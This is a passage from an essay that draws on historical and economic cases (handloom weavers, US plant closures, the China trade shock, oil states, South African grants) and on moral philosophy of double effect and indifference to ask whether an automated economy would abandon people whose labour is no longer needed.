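Bowring's argument was a reasonable objection to a minimum wage, but not to giving the weavers money. William Gillon, who supported the bill, pointed out that Parliament had just voted £20 million to West Indian slave owners when it abolished slavery. He invited Thomson to propose the same sum for the weavers and offered to second the motion. Thomson did not take up the offer. The slave owners had property that the law recognised and friends in Parliament. Fewer than a tenth of British men could vote before 1832, and the reform of that year gave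 few weavers the vote.

The weavers did receive help, mostly from their neighbours. Since the reign of Elizabeth I, the law had required English parishes to support the poor with a tax on local property. The economic historian George Boyer lists the unemployed and underemployed among the people this system helped, along with widows, children, the sick and the old. Many weavers came to rely on parish allowances to top up their wages.

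*The Plight of the Handloom Weavers and the state of Industry* reprints an 1827 report in which Parliament's Select Committee on Emigration described distress "bordering upon actual famine" in the cotton districts. The committee credited large charitable donations with preventing famine and possibly riots. But parish funds were nearly exhausted in many places, and some of the poorer people who paid the parish tax now needed relief themselves. The committee saw little hope that the weavers' jobs would return, and recommended a £75,000 scheme to settle about 1,200 families in North America. The scheme would have helped six or seven thousand people, when the trade had well over 200,000 workers.

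Historians disagree about how many weavers died. In *The problem of poverty*, a chapter of *The Handloom Weavers*, Duncan Bythell concludes that public and private charity kept them from "actually dying of want". The Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'* disputes this for east Lancashire, where weavers destroyed power looms over four days in April 1826. It reports that parish records show large numbers of early deaths from the beginning of that year, many among children and young adults. It gives no totals and acknowledges that researchers have collected little data on weavers' deaths. Epidemics and bad housing also killed many poor people in these years, so a count of early deaths would not by itself show how many people died for lack of food.

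Bowring also told the Commons about the handloom weavers of Dacca in Bengal, who had lost their export trade to the same English machines. He said that many had died of hunger and that most of the others had turned to farming. He used their story to argue that no law could save an obsolete trade. But their fate also suggests that the parish system mattered, since Dacca's weavers had nothing like it. The comparison is rough, because Bengal was poorer and ruled by a foreign company.

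The British weavers' story supports a weak form of the dependence argument. Parliament did little for people with no votes and little bargaining power, and some of the help was meant to prevent riots. The distress lasted for decades. According to Hansard, the home secretary confirmed new reports of it in 1842 and sent an official to investigate. Two years later, Lord Dalhousie told the Lords that he would have had to oppose another committee on silk weavers because there had already been so many inquiries (Hansard). Yet parishes went on supporting people whose work was worth very little, because an old law required it. But in 1834 Parliament made this relief much harsher, and one elderly weaver whom Maxwell quoted dreaded having to depend on the new system.

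### American workers after plant closures

American factory workers who lost their jobs in the late twentieth century could vote and lived in a far richer country, but many still suffered lasting losses. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs when their employers shrank. Several years later, the workers were still earning about 25% less than they otherwise would have.

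Job loss also seems to have shortened lives. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Sullivan and Till von Wachter matched the earnings records of Pennsylvania men to national death records. Among men who had worked steadily for one employer through the late 1970s, they compared those who left during a mass layoff in the early 1980s with similar men who did not. The men who lost their jobs had a 50–100% higher risk of death in the following year. If two in every thousand would normally have died that year, three or four did. Twenty years later, their annual risk was still 10–15% higher. Sullivan and von Wachter calculated that, if the effect lasted, a man who lost his job at 40 would die a year to a year and a half earlier.

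These job losses were not randomly assigned, so employers may have dismissed men who were already less healthy. Studying mass layoffs reduces that problem, because a firm that cuts a third of its staff has less choice about whom to dismiss. The results also come from long-serving male employees in one state during a deep recession, so other workers may have suffered less.

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a 2026 review by Chan, Bales and colleagues at Google DeepMind, finds similar harm in many countries. People who lose their jobs involuntarily tend to become less satisfied with life and less healthy, and lost income accounts for only part of this. How badly they suffer depends heavily on the support available and on how strongly people around them expect everyone to work. Unemployed people often become happier when they reach retirement age, even if their income and daily routine stay the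 same. Some of the harm therefore comes from the status of being unemployed, and that status would presumably change if hardly anybody had a job.

### The China trade shock

*The China Syndrome* (2013), by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, examines what happened when Chinese factories began to compete with American ones. It divides the United States into 722 local labour markets and compares places that made goods China was starting to export, such as furniture and toys, with places that made other things. To separate the effect of Chinese competition from changes in American demand, it uses China's exports to other rich countries to gauge how much Chinese industries had grown.

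They found that manufacturing jobs disappeared faster in the exposed places, and that wages fell outside manufacturing as well. For every $1,000 of additional Chinese imports per worker, annual household earnings fell by about $549 for each working-age adult, while government transfers rose by only about $58 per person. Transfers therefore seem to have replaced roughly a tenth of the lost earnings, though the two figures count slightly different populations. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the government programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports, paid out very little. Much more of the increase in transfers came from disability, retirement and medical benefits.

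In *Trade Adjustment* (2014), the three economists and Jae Song followed individual workers. Those in exposed industries earned less in total over the next 16 years than similar workers elsewhere, and the losses were worst for people whose pay was already low. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that Chinese competition had levelled off by about 2010, but the hardest-hit places still had lower employment rates and incomes almost a decade later.

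The most recent study, *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), used detailed employment records from 2000 to 2019. It found that after 2010, areas exposed to Chinese import competition gained more jobs than they had lost. Young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs accounted for almost all of the recovery, and few former factory workers moved into the new jobs. Most of those workers kept working but did not regain their old earnings, and few moved away.

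Suppose a factory closes and 400 people lose their jobs. Fifteen years later the town has 400 new jobs in a hospital and a warehouse, most of them held by people who were still at school when the factory shut. The town's employment figures show a full recovery, although many of the original 400 are still poorer than they were. *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition*, an NBER summary of the study, reports that most of the job growth went to Hispanic workers and smaller ethnic groups, while employment among American-born Black and White workers mostly declined. The population of the areas studied also grew, so a smaller share of people were working even though there were more jobs.

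The result suggests that total employment is a poor way to judge automation. It also weakens the idea that votes will protect people who lose their jobs. The former factory workers could vote, and Congress knew about the closures, but it never came close to replacing their lost income, possibly because they were a minority scattered across many districts, while shoppers everywhere benefited from cheaper goods. However, the figures come from a system with an unusually thin safety net, so they don't count against Bruenig's case for a stronger one.

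### Oil states

Drago and Laine compare income from AI to oil revenue, so oil states are the closest thing to a test of their argument.

Equatorial Guinea fits the prediction well. Oil companies found large reserves there in the 1990s, and for a time the country had one of the highest average incomes in Africa. But a household survey in 2006 found that about three-quarters of its people were poor. President Teodoro Obiang has ruled since 1979. Human Rights Watch reported in *"Manna From Heaven"?* (2017) that his government had spent most of the money on large construction projects and very little on health and education. With so few citizens, it could have afforded to spend much more on both.

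Norway, by contrast, saves most of its oil money in a national fund and finances generous public services. But it had been a democracy for decades and already had a national pension system when it found oil in 1969. Most Norwegian adults also have jobs and pay taxes. Norway shows that a government with oil can treat people well, but not that it would do so if it no longer needed them.

Qatar and the other Gulf monarchies are a better test, because they rely on foreigners for most private-sector work. They are not democracies, yet they support their citizens generously, often by giving them government jobs. According to Chan and colleagues, in 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. Many of these jobs are partly transfers, because they pay more than a private employer would for the same work. Chan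 and colleagues find that such jobs can sustain a high level of wellbeing, but they warn that people who depend on them are vulnerable if the government changes its mind.

Migrants get much less support than citizens, and sponsorship rules have long tied their right to stay to a particular employer. When businesses closed during the pandemic in 2020, many migrants lost their jobs and had to go home. If the support people got depended on how much their labour was needed, migrants would get more than citizens.

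A defender of the dependence argument could answer that each migrant is easy to replace, and that rulers need their citizens not to rebel. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of new spending on housing, jobs and benefits, which supports this answer. But if not rebelling counts as a contribution, almost any group that receives support can be called needed, which makes the argument harder to test. The answer also doesn't explain why Equatorial Guinea's rulers, who could also face a revolt, chose to spend so little on their people. They may have found repression cheaper, while the Gulf's ruling families had older obligations to other local families and tribes.

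*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* claims that most citizens of three oil-dependent states, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in "abject poverty". This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, and it overlooks how generous Gulf states are to their citizens. Saudi Arabia does have poverty, and Philip Alston, then the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, visited in 2017 and criticised the government for publishing so little information about it. But nothing suggests that most citizens are poor, and the evidence on public jobs suggests the opposite. The claim is closer to the truth for Venezuela, where surveys by local universities found that most households had fallen into poverty after the economy collapsed in the 2010s. That happened as oil income shrank, so it is not a simple case of a rich government neglecting people it did not need.

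### Whether oil makes governments less answerable

Individual countries can be chosen to fit almost any theory, so political scientists have looked for patterns across many countries. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that governments with oil money can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for stronger security forces. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he reported that since 1980 oil producers in the developing world had been about 50% more likely than other developing countries to have authoritarian governments.

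Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), arguing that comparing different countries can mislead. A badly governed country may have few other industries, so oil makes up most of its economy and appears to have caused the bad government. They collected data going back to 1800 and tested whether each country became less democratic as its own income from oil and minerals grew. They found no such pattern in general, and in some tests resource wealth went along with more democracy.

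Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from developing countries' oil. Many governments then took over the industry and collected the money themselves. Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil had made a move to democracy less likely since about 1980, but not before. This fits the dependence argument, which concerns the money a government receives rather than the oil in the ground. But a single shift around one date is limited evidence, since many other things changed in those years.

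Even if Ross is right, the finding is about whether people can remove their rulers, not whether they have enough to eat. Citizens of the Gulf monarchies have little power to remove their rulers but live well at those rulers' discretion, which is close to what Borretti fears for everyone in an automated economy.

### South Africa's grants

South Africa has had mass unemployment for decades. Statistics South Africa put the official rate at 31.9% in the third quarter of 2025, or more than 42% including people who wanted work but had stopped looking. Many of these people have never had a steady job, and employers show little sign of needing them soon.

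The state nevertheless supports a large part of the country's population of roughly 63 million. In 2025 it paid about 19 million grants a month, mainly to pensioners, disabled people and those looking after children. More than eight million other adults received a smaller payment called the Social Relief of Distress grant.

These grants grew as the demand for labour weakened, which is the opposite of what we would expect if governments supported people mainly for their labour. Under apartheid, mines and farms relied on large numbers of Black workers, but the government paid Black pensioners much less than White ones. It made the pensions equal only in 1993, when it was about to lose power and unemployment was already high. The democratic government that followed introduced a grant for poor children in 1998 and gradually extended it to older children. The constitution also gives people a right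 to social assistance if they cannot support themselves.

The anthropologist James Ferguson takes these grants as a sign of a new kind of politics. The title of his book *Give a Man a Fish* (2015) reverses the proverb about teaching a man to fish. Ferguson notes that fishing lessons are no use to someone no fishery will hire. He argues that many people in southern Africa see a cash payment as their "rightful share" of a country's wealth, owed to them as its members, rather than as charity or a wage. His account partly answers Li's question about who would act to keep surplus people alive, since in South Africa an elected government did.

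South Africa's grants are a reason for caution because they have been least generous to the people who most resemble workers replaced by machines. Until 2020, healthy adults of working age could get no regular grant for themselves, and many lived on a grandmother's pension. In 2025 the Social Relief of Distress grant, which is meant for this group, was 370 rand a month, or roughly $20, compared with about 2,300 rand for the old-age grant and 560 rand for the child grant. The distress grant covered less than half of the 796 rand a month that Statistics South Africa had estimated in 2024 a person needed just to buy enough food.

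Politicians also had their own reasons to pay. Millions of grant recipients can vote. The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant during the pandemic and let it end in April 2021. In July, after the former president Jacob Zuma went to prison, more than 350 people died in riots and looting. Later that month President Cyril Ramaphosa announced that the grant would return, and the government has extended it repeatedly since. The timing suggests that fear of unrest played a part, although the pandemic was also still destroying jobs. South Africa is therefore strong evidence that people can get support without valuable labour, but weaker evidence that they would keep it without votes or the power to disrupt.

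### The United States in late 2026

By late 2026 AI had not made American workers unneeded in general. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) put unemployment at 4.0%, although hiring had stalled. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers usually lay off more than 1.5 million people a month for all reasons. Because the count relies on company announcements, it may include cuts that companies would have made anyway, and it misses jobs that they quietly leave unfilled. Goldman also estimated that work connected with data centres had raised construction employment 319,000 above its previous trend.

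Labour's share of income changed more noticeably. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reported that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of national income in the third quarter. That put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. As in Restrepo's model, workers' share fell while most kept their jobs, but the figure does not show that AI caused the fall.

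### Why no case shows a whole population becoming unneeded

In each of these cases, most of the people around the unneeded group still had paid work. Lancashire's weavers lost their trade while mills, mines and railways were hiring, and their children often found jobs there. American factory towns were part of an economy that employed well over a hundred million people. Even in South Africa, about 17 million people had jobs in 2025, and their taxes helped pay for the grants. Gulf citizens could live without doing much of the work because migrants did it and people in other countries earned the money to buy their oil.

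People whose work was still needed also had reasons to help those whose work was not. They might be related to them, or fear losing their own jobs next. A mill worker in a parish that supported old weavers might one day need relief too. In some cases, those still needed could also put pressure on the government on behalf of people who had no bargaining power. None of these cases can show how much support would remain if nobody's work were needed and that help disappeared as a result.

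The difference could also make abandonment less likely. The weavers' parishes ran short of money because the neighbours they taxed were nearly as poor as the weavers, whereas a fully automated economy might produce far more than everyone needed. The American factory workers were a minority whom other voters could ignore. If machines did nearly everything, people without work would be the majority, and politicians would find them harder to ignore as long as their votes still counted.

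## Whether indifference is morally better than intent

Few of the people who let Britain's handloom weavers sink into poverty wanted them to be poor. Philosophers who ask whether this makes such conduct any better have mostly used small invented cases. Unlike historical events, these cases keep the harm the same and change only the agent's aim, so they are useful even though they can seem frivolous next to a famine.

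### Aiming at a death and foreseeing one

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), the British philosopher Philippa Foot compared a judge with a tram driver. A mob will kill five hostages unless the judge finds someone guilty of a crime. The judge doesn't know who committed it, but could save the hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed. The driver's runaway tram will kill five men working on the track unless he steers it onto another track, where it will kill one. In either case, one person would die instead of five, yet most people think the driver should steer towards the one man and are appalled by the idea of the judge framing an innocent man.

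One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. It holds that causing a harm as a foreseen side effect is sometimes permissible even when causing the same harm as a goal or a means would be wrong. The judge's plan requires the innocent man's death, but the driver's plan does not require the death of the man on the track. If that man managed to cling to the side of the tunnel, the driver would not get down and "brain him with a crowbar". Similarly, an owner who closes a factory only to cut costs does not need the workers to suffer.

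The American philosopher Warren Quinn defended the doctrine of double effect with a pair of bomber pilots and a pair of medical teams. The strategic bomber destroys an enemy factory, knowing that civilians nearby will die, while the terror bomber kills civilians to demoralise the enemy. Both medical teams face a new, deadly disease and can't treat everyone. One team treats the patients who are easiest to cure and has nothing left for the others. The other deliberately leaves the difficult cases untreated to learn how the disease develops. Quinn thought the terror bomber and the experimenting doctors needed a much stronger justification than the strategic bomber and the first medical team.

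It is hard to say what the terror bomber intends. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the plan requires the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. As Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) explain in *Quinn on Double Effect*, the bomber would lose nothing if the civilians came back to life afterwards. If the bomber does not strictly intend their deaths, the doctrine of double effect seems to permit almost anything.

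Quinn therefore revised the doctrine of double effect in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989). He argued that a choice is harder to justify if the agent deliberately affects people for some purpose and this harms them, whether or not the agent wants the harm itself. The terror bomber's choice meets this condition because he needs the bombs to hit civilians. Quinn thought such choices involved an offensive presumption that the victim is "available for one's purposes".

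### People who are neither useful nor in the way

The experimenting doctors benefit from having untreated patients to study, while other agents want to remove "an obstacle or difficulty that the victim presents", a phrase of Quinn's that McMahan quotes in *Nonresponsible Killers* (2018). Quinn suspected that we find it harder to justify exploiting people than eliminating them.

We can tell these cases apart by asking how the agent's plan would have gone if the victims had never existed. The doctors would have learned nothing. A landlord who burns down a building to get rid of the tenants would have been better off without them. It would have made no difference to an employer that has replaced its workers with machines. An economy with no use for people therefore seems to avoid both of the wrongs Quinn described.

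This defence fails once people have something that others want. Whoever evicts a family from an acre needed for a data centre is removing an obstacle. Cutting a pension is similar, because the treasury saves money only if pensioners stop receiving it, and would have saved even more if they had never existed.

McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, proposed a version of the doctrine that would probably cover stopping the pension. Under this version, it counts against an act if the agent intends some effect on a person and believes that effect is enough to cause serious harm in the circumstances. A treasury that stops the pension of someone with no other income intends the loss of income and knows that hunger will follow. An employer that saves money by ending people's wages may be in the same position. McMahan suggests that people who take part in a market implicitly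 consent to certain harms, which may explain why we let competitors ruin one another. But such consent means little if people had to sell their labour or starve.

The doctrine does not excuse every side effect, even when an agent neither uses people nor removes them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the benefit must be great enough to justify the harm, and plausible versions also require agents to look for less harmful alternatives. Foot describes merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. They wanted the money and had no interest in killing anyone. She compares them with unemployed gravediggers who hand out the same oil to create orders for graves, and regards both groups as murderers.

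Indifferent agents can meet these conditions only by luck. Someone who gives no weight to other people's suffering has not compared it with the savings or looked for a less harmful way to save the money. Double effect may therefore offer a defence to the factory owner who lost sleep over the closure, if her reasons were good enough, but it offers little to an owner who would not care whether the plan spared half the workforce or nobody.

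### Scanlon on permissibility and meaning

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks that an agent's aim rarely determines whether an act is permissible. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, he imagines a commander asking a prime minister to approve an air raid that would destroy a munitions factory and kill some civilians, whose deaths would probably weaken public support for the war. Scanlon thinks the prime minister should ask whether destroying the factory is important enough to justify the deaths, and that it would be absurd to reply that the answer depends on which of these results the commander would be aiming at. In his view, terror bombing is wrong because it has no military target that could justify the deaths. He thinks the terror bomber's intention reveals a fault in the bomber's reasoning but doesn't make the bombing wrong.

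Scanlon later called this other aspect of an act its "meaning". According to Grover's review of *Moral Dimensions*, an act's meaning depends on the agent's reasons and is relevant to blame. Suppose it is permissible for an owner to close a factory because it will never cover its costs again. Closing it is still permissible if she is secretly delighted to see the workers suffer, but her delight changes what the closure means to them and gives them good reason to resent her.

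By the same argument, indifference is no excuse. If a government has a duty to keep people from starving, it breaks that duty when it lets them starve, whether it despises them or has never thought about them.

McMahan gives an example that seems to count against Scanlon. A nephew asks his wealthy uncle to go out in a storm and roll up the car windows, at a one-in-a-million risk of being struck by lightning, and lightning kills him. In one version the nephew ignores the risk as negligible. In the other he hopes to inherit the uncle's money and sends him out because of the risk. McMahan thinks this difference in intention transforms the morality of the act. Scanlon could answer that the second nephew is wicked, but that his request was still permissible because the risk was so small.

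Scanlon's position is fairly new. In *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, McMahan (2009) reports that until about forty years earlier, moral philosophers generally agreed that intention could affect permissibility. Scanlon leaves open whether it sometimes does.

### Killing and letting die

Foot once found the arguments for double effect conclusive, but she came to prefer another explanation. She imagines a hospital that can save five patients by making a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom nobody can move. The sixth patient's death is a side effect, "being of no use to us", yet Foot thinks the hospital may not make the gas. By contrast, she thinks doctors may divide a scarce drug among five patients, even though a sixth needs the whole dose and will die without it. Making the gas would injure the sixth patient, whereas the doctors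 who divide the drug only fail to help. Foot concluded that the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them.

The deaths of people an economy did not need would also be of no use to anyone. If Foot is right, we should ask whether someone inflicted the harm or only failed to prevent it.

The American philosopher James Rachels argued that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thought that Jones behaved as badly as Smith. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, he applied the argument to people who could give money for famine relief and do not.

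The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes several replies. Frances Kamm thinks that if it would bring the boy back to life, we could kill Smith, who drowned him, but not Jones, who let him drown. This suggests that the two cases differ morally. Quinn argued that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad the act is without a justification. The police can enter a home for reasons that would not justify an ordinary citizen in doing so, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as anyone else's. Similarly, letting someone die may be easier to justify than killing, but just as bad when nothing justifies it.

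The bathtub cases also show less about indifference than they seem to, because Jones wants the boy dead as much as Smith does. Suppose a third man notices the boy drowning and keeps shaving because he doesn't want to get his sleeves wet. He would gain nothing from the death and would not mind if somebody else saved the boy.

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer's best-known example concerns someone in the third man's position. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), he imagines walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Rescuing the child would muddy his clothes, but almost everybody agrees that this is no excuse for walking on. Singer argued that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He thought this was true whether the child was ten yards away or in another country, and whether or not other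 people could also help.

Foot accepted that there is "surely something wrong with us" if we let people starve abroad, but thought it nonsense to equate this with sending them poisoned food. Quinn defended the distinction by arguing that if others were allowed to injure us whenever they stood to gain more than we would lose, our bodies would not really belong to us. Fiona Woollard adds that we also need some freedom to let harm happen, since otherwise our bodies and belongings would be at the disposal of anyone who needed them.

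This is a good reason to limit how much others can demand, but it hardly applies to the pond, where a rescue takes so little effort. The distinction between doing and allowing therefore gives the strongest excuse to people who would have to sacrifice a lot to help. The owners of machines could not easily use this excuse in an economy rich enough to feed everyone from a small fraction of its output.

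### When support stops

Abandonment is hard to classify as either doing harm or allowing it, because withdrawing support is an act, but the act is to stop helping. Two of McMahan's cases show the difficulty. In one, a person jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter places a free-standing net below and leaves to help elsewhere. An enemy of the jumper then pulls the net away. In the other, a man learns that his accountant has misunderstood him and is about to donate a tenth of his income to save people in a poor village, so he phones to stop the payment. Both the enemy and the man on the phone remove something that would have saved lives, but the enemy seems to kill the jumper, while the man on the phone only lets the villagers die.

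McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* argues that withdrawing protection counts as letting harm happen only if the agent provided the protection and it either needs further effort from the agent or has not yet taken effect. The enemy did harm because someone else had provided the net, whereas the man on the phone let harm happen because the money would have come from him and had not yet reached the village.

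By this test, an employer that stops paying wages lets harm happen, because the wages were its own money and it had to keep providing them each month. A company that drives a family off the land that feeds them does harm, because it did not give them the land and they could have gone on farming without its help. A pension that a worker has paid into for forty years is harder to classify, because the state sends the payments but the worker arguably provided the money.

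Other philosophers treat withdrawing support as a separate category. Timothy Hall thinks its morality depends largely on who has a right to the resource. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call withdrawing support "enabling" harm. They would require people to sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, but less than to avoid doing harm.

Many of these answers depend on who is entitled to what. Nozick would say that the grant money belonged to the taxpayers who funded it, so ending the grant took nothing from its recipients. The southern Africans Ferguson describes, who regard a cash payment as their rightful share of the country's wealth, could answer that the government had taken something of theirs. The distinction between doing and allowing can't settle this dispute, because whether ending the grant counts as doing harm or allowing it depends on who was entitled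 to the money.

McMahan's own article ends by doubting the distinction. He compares killing one person to save two with letting the two die and finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than a whole human life.

### Duties to people who depend on us

The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that we have special duties to people whose interests are especially vulnerable to our choices. On his account, parents owe their children more than strangers do because the children depend on them, and people should keep promises because others have come to rely on them. We can have such duties without volunteering for them, and they become stronger the more our choices affect the other person.

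Goodin reverses the dependence argument, because he thinks institutions owe support to the people who rely on them. His is a moral claim rather than a prediction, so he and the dependence argument could both be right. In that case, institutions would abandon people just when they owed them the most support.

One objection is that an employer could escape these duties by never letting anyone rely on it, for example by hiring only by the day. Goodin could welcome part of this result, since he also wanted to prevent people from becoming dependent on anyone who could exploit them. But a day labourer with no other way to earn a living still depends on whoever is hiring.

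### A company leaves the town it built

Suppose a mining company came to a remote valley forty years ago. It built houses, a clinic and a pumping station, and persuaded farming families to sell their land and move into the new town. Waste from the mine has made the river undrinkable, so the town's 2,000 residents depend on the company's pumps. The company can now dig the same ore elsewhere with machines, and leaving would save it £50 million a year. For a one-off £15 million, it could give a year's notice, help people move, and keep the pumps running until the regional government took over. Instead, it leaves within a week and spends nothing.

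The company was not using the residents, and they were not in its way. Its plan would have worked just as well if it had found a spring that gave them free water. But it could have avoided most of the harm for less than a third of its first year's savings, so it can't appeal to the doctrine of double effect.

By McMahan's test, the company lets harm happen when it stops the wages and switches off the pumps, since it provided both and both needed its continued effort. But it also polluted the river. The philosopher Nathan Hanna considers someone who poisoned a teapot earlier and can still warn the person who will drink from it. His intuition is that she must give the warning even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead, because otherwise she will have killed someone. Similarly, if the company leaves the residents without water, its own pollution will harm them, so its duty to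 them is stricter than a stranger's duty to rescue them.

Goodin would hold the company responsible even if the valley had never had a river, because the residents rely on its pumps and it knows this. He would let it leave once the residents had moved or the government was supplying their water, because they would no longer depend on it. If the company had gone bankrupt and could not pay the £15 million, the duty would pass to whoever could still help, most obviously the government.

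All of these arguments allow the company to leave the valley, but none of them justifies leaving in this way.

### Ill will and moral indifference

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks people deserve blame when their wrong actions reveal something bad about what they care about. This can be either ill will or moral indifference, a distinction she draws in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) and, with Timothy Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). People with ill will want something bad for its own sake, such as another person's suffering. Morally indifferent people lack concern for things that matter morally, such as whether others suffer or are treated fairly.

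The spiteful factory owner shows ill will, and the man who carries on shaving shows indifference. The clerk who liked the unemployed workers but left their applications in a drawer may show neither, if he was merely disorganised. "I didn't mean to hurt them" is therefore a poor excuse unless the speaker cared about not hurting them. Ignorance is also a poor excuse when it comes from indifference, as when an owner doesn't care enough to ask how many families would suffer.

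Indifference and intent can cause the same harm without being equally bad. A spiteful owner might close a profitable factory just to hurt people, which an indifferent owner would never do. Many people would blame the spiteful owner more than an indifferent one whose factory closure caused the same hardship.

### Whether indifference is more dangerous

Victims may still have more to fear from indifference. An enemy who wants their land may stop after getting it, and someone who exploits their labour has to keep them alive, as Engels observed about slave owners. An indifferent agent wants nothing from them, so they have nothing to bargain with. But they also can't bargain with an enemy whose goal is their death, so indifference isn't always worse in this respect.

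On the other hand, an indifferent agent gains nothing from the harm itself, which can make its behaviour easier to change. Suppose an owner can cut costs in two ways, and the one that saves 200 jobs costs £10,000 more. If the owner doesn't care about the workers, any subsidy above £10,000 will save the jobs. If the owner would pay £500,000 to see the workers suffer, the subsidy would have to be more than £510,000, and the owner might still look for another way to hurt them.

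The two arguments are compatible because the first is about what victims can do for themselves and the second is about what other people can do for them. Workers with no money or bargaining power can't offer the £10,000, but a government can. Indifference is therefore most dangerous when everyone who could change the agent's incentives is indifferent too. An indifferent agent is also harder to redirect when the harmful option saves a lot of money, because it has a large stake in the savings even though it has none in the harm.

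The health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness illustrates both points. Its manufacturer had nothing to gain from the harm and helped to correct it, but many such algorithms stayed in use.

### Who can be indifferent

People accuse companies, governments and markets, as well as individuals, of indifference. Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) offers a way to decide which of these could have such an attitude. On their account, an agent has goals and beliefs about the world, and can use those beliefs to pursue its goals. A group can be an agent if its members have procedures for reaching a joint view, keeping it consistent and acting on it.

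Suppose a company's policy is to close a plant if it is losing money and nobody will buy it, and otherwise to keep it open. Its three directors disagree:

| | Is it losing money? | Is there no buyer? | Should it close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board follows the majority in every vote, it contradicts its own policy. It could avoid the contradiction by letting the first two votes decide, but then the company would close a plant that two of its three directors wanted to keep open. List and Pettit use cases like this to show that a group's attitudes can differ from those of most of its members.

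Some philosophers think a group can be responsible for what it does if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the relevant reasons, and has control over its decision. Many firms and states meet these conditions. They can also be indifferent without feeling anything. A company that tracks every pound of savings and never considers who will be hurt gives no weight to harm in its decisions. Anyone who thinks blame requires a capacity to feel guilt will reject the idea that groups can be blamed, and will blame only the people in charge.

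If firms are agents, they may have less freedom than people to let harm happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm argues that some justifications for the distinction between doing and allowing harm appeal to an agent's personal point of view, and so might not apply to machines that have no experiences. A company likewise has no body or private life to protect from other people's demands, but its shareholders do, and they have a claim to its money.

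A market doesn't meet List and Pettit's conditions. Prices respond to shortages, but buyers and sellers have no procedure for forming a joint view, noticing that it is inconsistent, or deciding to act differently. A town can ask a company's board to keep a plant open, and the board can consider the town's reasons and reply, but a market has no such body to ask. A market can't deserve blame for its results, though they may be the same as those an indifferent agent would produce.

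Agents that take part in a market or make its rules, such as the mining company that left within a week, can still be to blame. There may remain some harm for which none of them is to blame, and Young meant her idea of shared responsibility for such cases. List and Pettit suggest that holding a loosely organised group responsible can encourage its members to organise, so that the group can then answer for what it does. For example, employers who say that none of them can afford to act alone could form an association. Unlike the market, a government that leaves people's survival to it can be indifferent.

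## How ordinary judgement and the law treat harm that was not aimed at anyone

An owner who closes a factory without caring what happens to the workers does not aim at their hardship, so defenders of the doctrine of double effect would call their hardship a side effect. Most people would probably still say she harmed the workers intentionally, judging by a well-known experiment about a company chairman.

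### The chairman who did not care

The American philosopher Joshua Knobe told people a short story in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003). A company's vice-president proposes a new programme that will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment.

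Knobe put the question to 78 people in a Manhattan park. Some read the version in which the programme would harm the environment, and the others read one in which it would help. The chairman had the same motive in both versions and didn't care about the effect on the environment in either. In a later article, Knobe reports that 82% of the first group said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of the second group said he helped it intentionally.

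The result has held up well. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated the experiment with about 8,000 people in many countries. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, puts the gap between the two groups at 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in the original. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (2026) tested 2,295 people in Germany and found an even sharper division, with 90.5% calling the harm intentional and only 7.5% calling the benefit intentional.

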